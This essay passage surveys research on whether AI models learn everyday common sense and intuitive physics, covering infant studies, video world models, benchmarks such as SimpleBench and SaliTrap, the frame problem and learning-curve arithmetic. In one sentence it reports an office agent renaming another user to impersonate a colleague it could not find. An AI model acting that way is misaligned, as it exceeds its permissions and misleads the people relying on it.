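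A newly hatched chick has had much less time to learn than a five-month-old infant. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024), researchers raised chicks in an artificial world where hidden objects did not stay where they had gone. The chicks saw thousands of these violations and not one normal event, yet they still behaved as though hidden objects persist, which they can't have learned from what they saw.

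If infants are born with some of their knowledge, their fast learning doesn't prove that a few thousand hours of experience contain all of it. This is a smaller problem for the data condition than it first appears, because almost any video of things passing behind other things also shows the regularity that evolution built into chicks. A general learner might pick it up quickly. *Modeling infant object perception as program induction* (Fränken, Lucas and colleagues, 2023) showed this in eight very simple simulated worlds, where a program inferred from a small number of examples that objects are rigid and persist. Real video is much messier than those worlds.

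Several groups have therefore trained models on what children see. The best-known study is by Vong, Wang, Orhan and Lake (2024), who used 61 hours of head-camera video from one child between the ages of 6 and 25 months. Their network learned to match each video frame with what an adult was saying at the time. When they gave it a word such as "ball" and four pictures, it picked the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The network had no built-in knowledge of objects or words.

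*On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (Vong and Lake, 2025) extended the work to three children, with seven times as much transcribed speech, and the networks again learned to link words with objects. This learning is harder because adults often name things that are out of view or lost in clutter. *Objects Before Words* (Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues, 2026) introduced a network that looks for objects first, but this built-in preference for objects improved on the original by only 2.6 percentage points. However, recognising a ball is much easier than predicting that it will roll off a table.

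### Surprise at impossible events

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, used the infant method to test an AI model for such expectations. The model, V-JEPA, had learned from ordinary videos by predicting descriptions of hidden parts. They gave it pairs of clips that were alike except that something impossible happened in one, such as a ball rolling behind a screen and never coming out. They measured surprise as the model's error in predicting what came next, and it passed if the error was larger for the impossible clip. It passed on 98% of pairs in the IntPhys test, 66% in GRASP and 62% in InfLevel, compared with the 50% that guessing would give on each. Nobody had trained it on these tests or built in the rule that objects persist.

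A version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of video still scored over 70% on every property in IntPhys. Garrido and colleagues conclude that core knowledge need not be built in. The 128-hour figure is a little misleading, because they kept total training at the equivalent of 30 years, so the model saw the same video about 2,000 times. They also used whichever length of preceding video worked best for each model on each property. V-JEPA did no better than an untrained network on collisions or on whether solid things can pass through each other, both of which matter for a glass near a table edge.

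V-JEPA counts as a successor on the same-recipe reading of "current", but that doesn't affect what the videos contain. The result also doesn't seem to require LeCun's design. Garrido and colleagues found that a pixel-prediction model did little better than chance, but *Back to the Features* (2025) reports that Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, scored between 98% and 100% on each part of IntPhys.

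Those scores come from simple scenes. For *IntPhys 2* (2025), researchers who included some of V-JEPA's own team built busier ones with moving cameras, and most models fell to chance while people remained nearly perfect. Su and colleagues then compared models with very different training on this test:

| What the model learned from | Correct |
|---|---|
| 472 hours of head-camera video from three children | 50% |
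| 128 hours of online tutorials | 54% |
| Over 1.73 million hours of mixed video | 52% |
| People, for comparison | 96% |

Neither more video nor video from a child's point of view made a visible difference. Su and colleagues suggest that models may also need records of movement and action. Their results fit that idea, but also fit other explanations. The surprise scores for possible and impossible clips were so close that a little noise could determine which was higher.

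A model's surprise, measured as its error, may also come from the wrong part of the video. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) marked where and when each impossible event became visible, and measured the model's error there as well as over the whole video. For one V-JEPA model trained on children's video, the two measures disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs. In 19 of these, the model passed on the whole video but failed at the impossible event, so its pass came from error elsewhere in the video. In the other 24, it passed at the event but failed on the whole video. By the end of its training the model was still near chance on both measures, so better scoring would not have lifted it much above chance.

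A model of a different design has since learned much more from the same children's video. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained it on 868 hours of recordings from 34 children. The model receives one whole frame and a tenth of another taken less than half a second later, and has to predict the rest of the second frame. That tenth reveals little about how things look but a lot about how they have moved, so the model has to work out which parts of the scene move together. In short clips of a hand moving one or two objects, it predicted the outcome correctly almost every time for nearly all the kinds of event tested, such as the hand pulling away the support beneath an object. It did about as well after training on 132 hours from a single child. A V-JEPA model trained on the children's video did worse.

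This is good evidence that a child's-eye view contains at least some everyday physics and that V-JEPA was poor at extracting it. The test was lenient, though, because the researchers told the network where the hand would end up and counted a prediction as correct if it was closer to the real outcome than the starting frame was. They also did not test hidden objects, because two frames are too few. A weaker form of Spelke's view is still tenable. Aw and colleagues supply fixed procedures for getting depth or an object's outline from the network's predictions, and they suggest that evolution may have supplied something similar. They call this "architectural nativism", meaning that knowledge is learned using inborn machinery.

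These physics tests also leave out agents, the other half of the kitchen example. None of them checks whether a model expects a child to reach for what she wants. Text probably supplies more knowledge of agents than of physics, because people constantly write about what others want, promise and resent.

### What the camera doesn't record

A camera can't record some of the information the father uses. A pan of hot oil can look just like a pan of cold oil, and a hand holding an egg looks much like a hand holding a stone, though the grip must be quite different. Video also doesn't capture the smell of gas. Sensors can fill some of these gaps. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) notes that BabyView, the collection that Aw and colleagues used, adds instruments that record how the child's head moves. These instruments don't measure how hard the child squeezes a toy. Text can fill other gaps, since many people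 have written that oil stays hot and that a smell of gas means danger. A model could answer questions about both without sensing either, but a robot that has to pick up the egg needs something closer to touch.

The hardest thing to recover from recordings is what would have happened after a different action. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 home videos, a pan's handle sticks out over the edge of the cooker. In 990 of them there is no small child in the room and no accident. In nine of the other ten, an adult moves the pan before the child gets to it, and in the last, the child pulls the handle and gets burned. A model that predicts what usually follows will learn that a protruding handle is followed by a burn once in 1,000 times, or once in ten when a child is present. A parent with a child in the room needs to know what will happen if the handle is left there. Only one video bears directly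 on that, and such videos become rarer as people take more care. In the notation of causal inference, P(burn | handle out) is easy to estimate from the videos, but the parent needs P(burn | *do*(leave the handle out), child present), where *do* marks an action that someone chooses to take.

LeCun builds this distinction into his definition of a world model, quoted by Brown University (2026). The model has to predict the next state of the world from the present state and "an action that you imagine taking". V-JEPA as Garrido and colleagues tested it can't do this, because it predicts only as an observer. Garrido and colleagues mention that an agent may have to handle objects itself to learn how they interact. Aw and colleagues' network partly addresses this, and it learned without any record of actions. They can shift a small patch of an object in the image and see what the network predicts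 will move with it, which works as a crude imagined push. But such pushes last less than half a second, and the consequences the father cares about take several seconds and involve a person.

Other evidence can help with these longer consequences. A model's training data may show children pulling tablecloths, toys and dogs' tails, and may include a safety leaflet about pan handles. That is probably enough for the answering reading, so the data condition looks likely to hold there. The acting reading probably also needs recordings that pair each movement with its result, including clumsy movements that a careful adult would avoid. These recordings are expensive to collect, but robots can make many of the necessary mistakes safely, using cold water and a doll.

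## What tests of everyday understanding show

Researchers have mostly tested machines for common sense by asking questions, at first only in writing and later with pictures and video. Models now pass most of the written tests. Critics often reply that flaws in the questions let a model answer correctly without the knowledge being tested. Failures need scrutiny too, since a model may have learned that hot oil burns and still misread a photograph of it.

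### Trophies, suitcases and trick questions

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge. Each item is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or so:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small.

The reader has to work out what "it" refers to, which is the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. Grammar doesn't settle this, so the reader has to know that things fit only into containers larger than themselves. Levesque expected the shared wording to defeat programs that merely count which words occur together.

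For about seven years, no system beat guessing on the original 285 examples of the Winograd Schema Challenge. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first to do so, in 2018, got 57.1% right, where guessing gives 50%. A year later, a version of the language model RoBERTa scored 90.1%, about the human level. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains that the successful developers fine-tuned large pretrained language models on problems of the same kind. The critics Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus co-wrote the paper, so the word "defeat" in its title is a concession.

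They accepted that programs had passed the test without accepting that the programs had common sense. Some items had weaknesses that a program could exploit. For example, if an item says that a glass fell on a rug but "it" didn't break, a program can choose the glass as the meaning of "it" because "glass" and "break" often occur together, without knowing what happens to falling glasses.

Three successors appeared in 2019. WinoGrande has about 44,000 items in the Winograd style, and its makers filtered out many that could be solved by word association. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most sensible of four continuations of an everyday scene. In PIQA, it chooses the better of two ways to do a practical job, such as separating an egg. When HellaSwag came out, people scored above 95% and the best model scored below 48%. Four years later, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 95.3% on HellaSwag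 and 87.5% on WinoGrande, where people score 94%. On PIQA, model scores rose from 77% to about 90% in two years, while people score 95%. Most of these gains came from larger networks and more text.

*Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* presents SimpleBench, a test intended to collect questions that ordinary people still answered better than AI models. Its more than 200 questions cover space and time, social situations and deliberate tricks. Each has six options, so guessing gives 17%. Nine people averaged 83.7%, while OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from 2024, scored 41.7%. By November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro had scored 76.4%, and in June 2026 Mikhail Doroshenko's newsletter listed Claude Fable 5 at 81.9%. A September 2026 summary of the leaderboard on Tabbit puts Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5%.

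So the title is out of date, though the models' lead is too small to mean much. The nine people answered only 225 questions in all, 25 each, so chance alone could move their average by about five points either way. They were also native English speakers with at least school-level mathematics. The safest reading is that the best models now do about as well as a small group of fairly educated adults on short written puzzles.

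### Walking to the car wash

A question that spread online in early 2026 was much simpler than most of those in SimpleBench. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. They should drive, because the car has to be there. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 this question twenty times without further instructions, and it recommended walking every time.

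Jo then changed the prompt. Telling the model about the car, including where it was parked, raised the success rate only to 30%. Telling the model to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result before answering raised the rate to 85%, and doing both raised it to 95%. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 100 times out of 100 with the four-step instructions alone. When the same instructions were part of two longer prompts like those companies use in products, it was right 0 times out of 20 with one and 6 times out of 20 with the other. A published failure rate for this question therefore depends as much on the prompt as on the model.

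*The Model Says Walk* (2026) examines how models reach the answer. Six of its seven open-weight models (models that anyone can download) answered "walk". The researchers then varied the distance and compared each model's preference for walking to the car wash with its preference for walking to a coffee shop, where nobody needs a car. A person would drive to the car wash whether it was 20 metres or two kilometres away. In all seven models, however, the preference for walking fell with distance along much the same curve as for the coffee shop. Mentioning the car wash lowered the whole curve by a roughly constant amount, which ranged across the models from 2.0 to 10.1 in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds).

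Suppose a model's odds for walking to a coffee shop 100 metres away are 100 to 1. Lowering the log-odds by 2 divides the odds by e², or about 7.4, which leaves them at 13.5 to 1, so the model still recommends walking. Lowering the log-odds by 10 divides the odds by about 22,000, so it recommends driving. GPT-OSS-120B, the one model that usually gave the right answer, seems to have done so because of a large shift towards driving. But like the other models' answers, its answer still depended on the distance, as if a short enough trip might make the car unnecessary.

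*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger test of the same weakness, called SaliTrap. Each of its 1,145 requests contains something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or lighting a lighter 50 metres under the sea, along with many distracting numbers. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models tested, refusing the impossible plan in 54.8% of cases. GPT-5.5 refused in 45.5%, and eight models refused in less than 30%.

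These rates come from questions that Wu and colleagues selected for difficulty. They rewrote each question until a strong model failed it, then kept the five best versions of each scenario. They say that SaliTrap doesn't estimate how often such mistakes happen in everyday use. The kind of mistake is more informative than the rates. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, detected the problem and refused in 27.1% of cases, but in another 44.0% it detected the problem and went ahead anyway. Models could often supply the missing fact when the researchers asked about it without the distracting task, so they often contained the knowledge but lacked the contextual judgement to apply it.

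Developers have since replaced the models tested in all four papers. A correct answer to the car-wash question itself would now prove little, because thousands of web pages explain it. Variants are more useful, and *The Model Says Walk* includes two, about filling a tank at a petrol station and replacing a flat tyre at a tyre shop.

Models are similarly sensitive to wording when asked about other people's beliefs. In one standard test, a character sees a closed container with the wrong label, and the model has to say what the character thinks is inside. Song, Han and Goodman (2026) survey many such studies in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* and report that newer models solve most standard versions but often fail after small changes, such as making the container transparent so that the character can see what is in it. Most of the models in the survey are old, so it is better evidence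 that tests should include such variants than that current models still fail them.

### Balls, levers and falling dominoes

Models have done less well on pictures and video. On the video test IntPhys 2, people scored 96%, while the models in Su and colleagues' comparison scored near chance. The test is unusual in having a human score. Three tests from 2026 cover a wider range of models.

In *PhysicsMind*, Mak, Zhu and colleagues (2026) filmed and simulated simple tabletop experiments on balance, levers and inertia, such as pulling a sheet of paper out from under an object. Models answered multiple-choice questions about where things would end up. Most of the published scores are multiples of one twentieth or one twenty-first, which suggests that each of the test's six parts had about 20 questions.

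*ChronoPhyBench* (Zhu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives a model eight frames from a few seconds of real video. The model then has to pick the next frame from three or six candidates, or put three or four later frames in order. Each task has 400 items.

*DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026) uses 854 drawings, each showing a side view of a contraption with ramps, pendulums, seesaws and dominoes, and little figures standing in the way. The model must say which figures would die if a figure at the top pushed a ball. The drawings come in pairs that differ in one measurement, just enough to change whether one figure dies. A model that gives the same answer for that figure in both drawings scores exactly 50% on it.

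| Test and task | Items | Guessing | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysicsMind, balance | about 40 | 25% | 70% (GPT-5) |
| PhysicsMind, inertia | about 40 | 25% | 85% (o4-mini) |
| ChronoPhyBench, next frame from six | 400 | 17% | 70.5% (GPT-5.5) |
| ChronoPhyBench, four frames in order | 400 | 4% | 46.5% (Seed 1.8) |
| DominoBench, the figure whose fate changes | 854 | 50% | 75% (GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1-Sol) |

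PhysicsMind is the least current of these tests. The newest models it tested were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since replaced, and nobody seems to have published scores for their successors. Scores ranged from about chance to 85%. The top score is less impressive than it looks, because half of the inertia questions were so easy that Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open-weight model, got 95% of them right. Mak and colleagues also had seven video generators show what a lever would do. In the best generator's videos, the lever ended in the right position 48% of the time, and they estimated that guessing would be right 50% of the time.

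ChronoPhyBench covers 25 models up to GPT-5.5, so it is one generation behind. DominoBench is nearly up to date. Its 30 models include Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and three versions of Gemini 4, as well as Claude Fable 5.2 on 124 of the items. They do not include GPT-6.2 Astra or Neon.

None of the three gives a human score, so it is hard to say whether they test common sense. One pair of drawings in DominoBench shows a seesaw with spikes above a figure who is lying down. A ball drops into a bucket at one end, and a stone counterweight holds up the spiked side. The spikes come down if the counterweight is 1.25 squares wide and stay up if it is 1.50. Claude Opus 5.5 got both drawings wrong, but most adults would probably have to guess too. They know that a heavy ball can tip a seesaw, but they would want to test this one before trusting it.

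Another result from the same paper is closer to a test of what adults know. Four Claude models were right 85% to 90% of the time about the characters whose fate was the same in both drawings. They were right 57% to 61% of the time about the character whose fate changed, and this rose to between 82% and 86% when Ferrara gave them the deciding calculation with its numbers. The models seem to follow the general course of a chain reaction but miss the quantity that decides a close case. Their confidence is more worrying, because a sensible adult who can't tell whether the spikes will fall knows that they are unsure. In roughly two thirds of cases or more, the models gave the character whose fate changed a probability of death of at least 80% or at most 20%, and these confident answers were right only about 60% of the time.

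*TriPhysBench* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is even further from testing common sense. More than three quarters of its 410 questions about 200 videos require a numerical estimate, such as the kinetic energy of a mechanic's hand during a bicycle repair. A mechanic can repair a bicycle without knowing that number. The best of six models, Gemini 3.6 Flash, answered 50.38% of the questions correctly.

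By contrast, *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks that most adults could attempt. A model views a scene, chooses which objects and parts to inspect more closely, and describes how to do a job without the usual tool, for instance by cutting the tape on a box with the jagged edge of a key. The strongest models solved under 25% of the 333 tasks. They tended to choose a conspicuous object and overlook the part that mattered, which resembles the car-wash mistake. The models tested included GPT-5.4 but not GPT-6, which came later. Fine-tuning on similar tasks more than doubled the score of one Qwen3-VL model, so some of the failure may be a habit that training can correct.

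### When a score is too high or too low

Leaked questions can inflate a score. Suppose 30% of a test's items were in a model's training data with their answers, and the model can solve 60% of the others. If it reproduces every leaked answer, it will score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 72%. Outsiders can rarely check for leaks, because developers seldom publish their training data. The best defence is to write new questions after training has finished. This is easy with DominoBench, whose program can generate new contraptions.

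A model may also be able to answer questions about a picture or video without seeing it. Researchers test for this by removing the picture or video and asking the same questions again. Besides the frame tasks, Zhu and colleagues have 10,000 ordinary multiple-choice questions about their videos. GPT-5.4 answered 98.22% of these correctly with the video and 95.01% without it, so the video raised its score by only 3.21 percentage points.

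It doesn't follow that GPT-5.4 made poor use of the video, because blind guessing had left only 499 questions for the video to help with. The share it recovered is

(98.22 − 95.01) / (100 − 95.01) = 3.21 / 4.99 ≈ 64%

For GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, a much smaller model, the video raised the score by more, from 78.61% to 84.67%, but this was only 28% of the possible improvement. (Both shares are net figures, since a video may also lead a model to change a right answer to a wrong one.)

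Data from Zhu and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4, the only closed model in this comparison, does use the video, although they conclude that leading closed models "frequently bypass visual reasoning entirely". In another control, they kept the video but wrote questions that contradicted it, for example by saying that a train was moving left when it was moving right. GPT-5.4 still scored 93.66%. GLM-4.6V-Flash fell from 90.11% to 44.00%, so the criticism fits that model much better. The scores without the video mainly show that the questions were too easy to guess, perhaps because Gemini wrote the first drafts. Guessing well also takes some knowledge of the everyday world, such as that a dropped apple will fall.

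Faulty questions usually lower a good model's score. Ferrara threw out 73 of his first 500 pairs because the simulator had recorded a death when the moving object hadn't touched the figure in the drawing. If he had kept them, a model that predicted the motion perfectly would have lost marks. In ChronoPhyBench's frame task, some models saw a hairdryer pointed at a piece of paper and chose a picture of the paper far away instead of the correct next frame, in which it was just starting to flutter. The paper did end up far away, so calling this mistake a failure to understand physics seems harsh.

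Misreading a picture can also look like poor understanding. Mak and colleagues found that models often misread the small labels giving the weights on a lever, and then reasoned from the wrong numbers. The style of the pictures mattered too, as GPT-5 got 70% of the balance questions right on real videos but 35% on simulated ones, although balance works the same way in both. Replacing the picture with an exact written description can help separate misreading from poor understanding. When Ferrara did this on DominoBench for three Claude models, their accuracy on the deciding figure was 60% to 64%, compared with 57% to 59% from the drawings. Misreading the picture therefore explains few of the mistakes on DominoBench, and most come from failing to work out what will happen.

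### What a high score supports

If understanding means answering questions correctly, a high score is nearly direct evidence of it, provided the questions are new, they can't be answered without the picture, and ordinary adults have taken the same test. On written questions, the best models are probably close to this standard already, except that irrelevant details can mislead them, a weakness nobody has measured well in the newest models. The evidence for pictures is much less complete. The tests are mostly about balls, levers and blocks, and a model could get full marks on all of them without recognizing what people want, such as a child who wants to see what is sizzling. A better test would show hundreds of ordinary scenes and compare the model's suggestions with the range of answers that adults give.

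If common-sense understanding means acting sensibly, correct answers are not enough to show it. In SaliTrap, models that had stated the problem with a plan still went ahead with it. Interactive tests come closer to measuring this ability. In the abstract games of ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra generally needs about as many moves as people once it has worked out the rules, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. But those games don't include everyday physical hazards such as hot objects. A low score on simple questions about kitchens would be a good reason to doubt a kitchen robot, while a high score would only justify trying it out.

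For the unsupervised reading, even a perfect score would add little evidence, because nobody chose the questions to match the situations a machine will meet. Wu and colleagues kept questions that models got wrong, and SimpleBench was designed to include questions that people answer better than models do. Claude Opus 4.7's 45% failure rate on SaliTrap and Claude Fable 5.1's 13% on SimpleBench therefore can't be used to estimate how often a model would go wrong in a week of looking after the father's kitchen, which would take data from kitchens.

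## Whether learned judgement carries over to unfamiliar situations

A kitchen robot's training data might include thousands of cookers, small children and doorbells, but not this particular child with this particular pan while a caller shouts through the letterbox. The generalisation condition requires the robot to act sensibly in that situation anyway. Much of the difficulty is knowing which things in the room matter, a problem AI researchers encountered long before anyone trained a large network.

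### The frame problem

McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a program that would decide what to do by inferring, in a formal language, that a strategy would achieve its goal. Such a program needs statements about what each action changes and what it leaves unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an example. A programmer writes that painting a thing changes its colour and that moving it changes its position. Someone then paints a red object blue and moves it into the garden. The two statements don't rule out that moving a thing also changes its colour, so the programmer has to add that it doesn't before the program can infer that the object is still blue. M actions and N properties require nearly MN of these extra statements, so 100 actions and 1,000 properties require almost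 100,000.

Logicians have largely solved this narrow problem by letting a program assume that nothing changes without evidence to the contrary. Philosophers use the same name for a harder problem. Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) introduces it with a story about a robot whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery and the bomb are both on a wagon, and the robot pulls the wagon out to save the battery. It has the bomb's location in memory but doesn't infer that the bomb will come out too, and it is blown up. Its designers build a second robot that deduces the side effects of its plans, but the bomb goes off just after it has proved that pulling the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant, but the bomb goes off while it is still listing implications to ignore.

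Sorting facts by relevance can take as much work as thinking about them. A designer can't do the sorting in advance, because relevance depends on the task. If a robot takes a cup from a cupboard to make tea, it matters that the cup is now within reach of the teapot, but if the robot is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that part of the shelf is now bare. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and critic of AI, saw a regress here, because a program can recognise the context only by picking out relevant features, and to do that it needs a wider context. Jerry Fodor argued that anything might turn out to be relevant. For example, the radio in the father's kitchen becomes relevant if the station interrupts a song to report a gas leak in his street.

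Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines the frame problem as the difficulty of explaining how a system can be sensitive to "context-dependent relevance". This sensitivity is very close to contextual judgement, so a model that fully met the generalisation condition would have to deal with the frame problem.

### Solved, avoided or hidden

For an input of a given length, a trained network does about the same amount of computation however much knowledge its parameters encode. Training has made some features of the input affect the output strongly and others hardly at all, so the network doesn't go through a list of facts to find the relevant ones. It therefore never gets stuck deducing irrelevant facts before it produces an output. In this sense, learned models avoid the part of the frame problem that concerns computing time.

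Today's models can still act promptly and overlook the bomb, as Dennett's first robot did. Jo calls the car-wash question a clean modern example of the frame problem, because the question never mentions where the car is and a person fills this in at once. *ProRAC* (2025) matches language models' mistakes about actions to three old problems in AI: the frame problem; the ramification problem, which concerns indirect effects, such as a spoon moving with the cup it is in; and the qualification problem, which is that nobody can list everything that has to be true for an action to work. Having the car with you at the car wash is one such precondition.

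Dreyfus said that some early robots "finesse rather than solve" the frame problem, because they responded to fixed features of their surroundings and not to what those features meant in context. His criticism fits the models in *The Model Says Walk* fairly well, since the stated distance kept influencing them even when the errand required the car.

Some evidence suggests that learned judgement does carry over. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, Oka (2025) asked 13 model set-ups to act as a city guide and gave them a list of ten facts, including a building that could collapse at any moment, mimosa in bloom and free ice cream at a shopping mall. Each had to say which facts affected the route to the library, then revise the route when a path closed and the visitor also wanted to catch a train. Several commercial models, all since replaced by newer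 ones, scored consistently high over five attempts. But the list removed most of the problem, because ruling out irrelevant facts is much easier than thinking of a relevant one that nobody has mentioned.

When a model correctly judges what is relevant, its judgement depends on billions of parameters, and nobody can inspect them to see where it will fail. A model that has learned what usually matters will look just like one with good judgement until the usual features mislead it. To that extent, learned models hide the frame problem. Human judgement is no easier to inspect, and people often overlook consequences they had all the information to foresee, but people have thousands of years of experience of how other people go wrong.

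### Failures that keep coming

Ernest Davis and Marcus think that models have mostly learned what usually matters. In a late 2024 essay, they use this to explain why each new model makes new mistakes. Developers can fix any one published example, but nobody has found a robust solution. One model's answer to Davis implied that an astronaut on the far side of the moon could see the Earth. In a test of office work, a software agent that couldn't find the right colleague on the chat system changed another user's name to that colleague's.

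Developers have since replaced those models, and we should expect a steady supply of published failures whether the argument is right or wrong. If the share of everyday questions that models get wrong falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 while people ask a hundred times as many questions, people will see ten times as many mistakes and will probably post more of them. A new model's success on last year's famous failures also proves little, because its developers have read about them.

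The failure rate of successive models on fresh examples would settle whether learned judgement carries over. After each model finished training, researchers would write a new batch of everyday situations, following the same instructions each time, and keep every item, not just those a model failed. They would also test older models and ordinary adults on each batch to check that the batches were equally hard. If three successive models failed on 20%, 8% and 3% of their fresh batches, learned judgement would be carrying over, and Davis and Marcus would be wrong. If the figures were 20%, 19% and 18%, while failures on the old batches dropped almost to zero, developers would only be fixing known failures.

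Nobody seems to have published such a series for everyday situations. SaliTrap can't provide one, because Wu and colleagues kept rewriting its questions until a model failed. Song and colleagues report that in older models, biases that developers had reduced in one context often came back when the context changed, which favours Davis and Marcus's view.

Davis and Marcus also doubt that a robot could get its common sense by simulating what will happen, as the physics engine in a video game does. Simulation works well, they say, only under four conditions:

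- the task is to predict something
- there is an accurate physical model
- accurate information about shapes and physical properties is available
- fairly precise predictions are useful

The father's situation fits these conditions poorly. He has to choose what to do, nobody has an accurate model of a three-year-old, and he hasn't measured the oil. He also doesn't need the exact path of the falling pan, since "she could pull that over" is enough. The first condition seems too strict, because a planner can choose an action by predicting the result of each one it considers. The others are a serious problem for hand-written physics engines. Learned world models may not need to meet all of them, and LeCun's JEPA is deliberately designed to avoid precise prediction.

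Davis and Marcus would instead build a system that reasons explicitly about entities, their properties, and how they interact in space and persist in time. They have built part of it, a symbolic model of containers that can draw conclusions from very incomplete information, which they describe as hardly elegant and as one small facet of the challenge. In 2015 they concluded that no single technique would be enough and that a solution would probably need new ones. Their approach is still a research programme, with no finished system whose failure rate could be compared with a language model's.

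### The arithmetic of rare situations

Marcus raises the same worry in the 2023 essay *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes*, arguing that however much data developers train on, there is always something new. This is true under quite general assumptions, but how much it matters depends on how often new situations arise.

Suppose that every situation belongs to some kind, and that kind *k* turns up with probability θₖ. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, gives the chance that the next situation is of a kind that did not occur among the first *n*:

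Eₙ = Σₖ θₖ(1 − θₖ)ⁿ

Kind *k* comes as a surprise if it is missing from all *n* earlier situations, which has probability (1 − θₖ)ⁿ, and then turns up next, which has probability θₖ. The sum adds the product of these two probabilities over all kinds.

In practice nobody knows the probabilities. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good found a way to work without them while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next case is of a new kind is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of cases. If a log of 10,000 household incidents contains 69 kinds that occurred exactly once, the next incident has a chance of about 69/10,000, or 0.69%, of being a new kind. The estimate assumes that the next incident comes from the same sort of household as those in the log.

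How quickly this chance falls with more data depends on how the frequencies are spread. If there are 1,000 equally common kinds, it falls exponentially. Hutter was more interested in power laws, where a few kinds are common and many are rare. For example, if the *k*-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/*k*², the tenth most common is a hundredth as frequent as the first. With these frequencies scaled to add up to 1, his approximation gives Eₙ ≈ 0.69/√*n*.

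| Cases seen | Chance of a new kind, 1,000 equally common kinds | Chance of a new kind, frequency proportional to 1/*k*² |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 2.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.69% |
| 40,000 | practically zero | 0.35% |
| 1,000,000 | practically zero | 0.07% |

Because of the square root, halving the unseen share takes four times the data. Reducing it to one in a million would take about 480 billion cases. More generally, if frequencies are proportional to 1/*k*^(α+1), the unseen share falls as *n*^(−β), where β = α/(1 + α). The closer α is to zero, the more slowly the share falls. At α = 0.1, halving it takes 2¹¹, or 2,048, times the data. Word frequencies roughly follow this pattern. In the first 20,469 words of one book, Hutter found that more than half of the different words appeared only once.

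Nobody has measured α for kitchens, so these figures are only illustrations. Developers can also stage or simulate rare situations instead of waiting for them to occur. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) treats the choice of training cases as a mathematical problem, in which the best mix can differ from the mix of cases the system will meet in use. But developers can stage only the kinds of situation that somebody has met or thought of.

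### Why a learner that reuses parts can do better

The learner in Hutter's calculation is a lookup table. It stores every case with its right answer, repeats that answer when the same kind of case comes up, and cannot answer any other kind. He chose it because it was the simplest learner he could analyse, and he calls it totally unrealistic as a model of deep learning. Novikov derives the same power law from a more general model of experience, in which a learner either has or hasn't mastered each situation, and he notes that his model leaves out transfer and generalisation.

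A learner that reuses what it knows about the parts of a situation can need far fewer examples than one that memorises whole situations. If each situation in a kitchen combines one of 100 hazards, one of 100 kinds of person and one of 100 interruptions, all equally common, then 300 parts make a million combinations. After 1,000 random situations, the next combination will be new 99.9% of the time, but the chance that it contains a part that has never come up is only about 3 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.013%. If the learner has worked out what each part contributes, and the contributions combine in a regular way, it can handle nearly every combination after those 1,000 examples, while a memoriser would need millions.

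People seem to do something like this. Marcus gives the example of a driver who has hardly ever met a parade but can still reason that there are a lot of people in the road, so it would be best to stop and wait. He said the driving systems of 2016 were just memorising. If he was right, they would have the same chance as the lookup table of handling an unfamiliar situation.

The example is a favourable one, because parts don't always combine in a regular way. The right response to a pan of hot oil is different when a three-year-old is beside it than when a fourteen-year-old is, and seeing this is the contextual judgement at issue. The parts also have a long tail, since shops keep selling new appliances. Hutter considers a learner that groups similar situations. If someone could fix the groups in advance, his formula would nearly apply, with groups in place of kinds. He thinks it more plausible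 that the grouping would change as data came in, and he has no formula for that case.

Measured errors in large networks fall as power laws when developers add data, as they do for Hutter's memoriser. But Novikov shows that three distinct mechanisms produce curves of the same shape, and concludes that we can infer little about a system's internal structure from its learning curve. To find out whether a model reuses parts, researchers have to test it on new combinations.

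### Carrying skills into new games

Models carry some of what they learn from one task to another, but the gains are modest. General pretraining improved EMMA's driving slightly. Training on ordinary videos prepared V-JEPA for simple test scenes but not for busier ones.

Reasoning at answer time may help more. A model that writes out intermediate steps can combine two facts that never appeared together in its training data. Jo's four-step instructions helped with the car wash question in this way, at least until *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* placed them inside longer prompts. Jo attributes the gain to naming the goal rather than to step-by-step reasoning in general, because once the model has written that the aim is to wash the car, it follows that the car has to be at the car wash.

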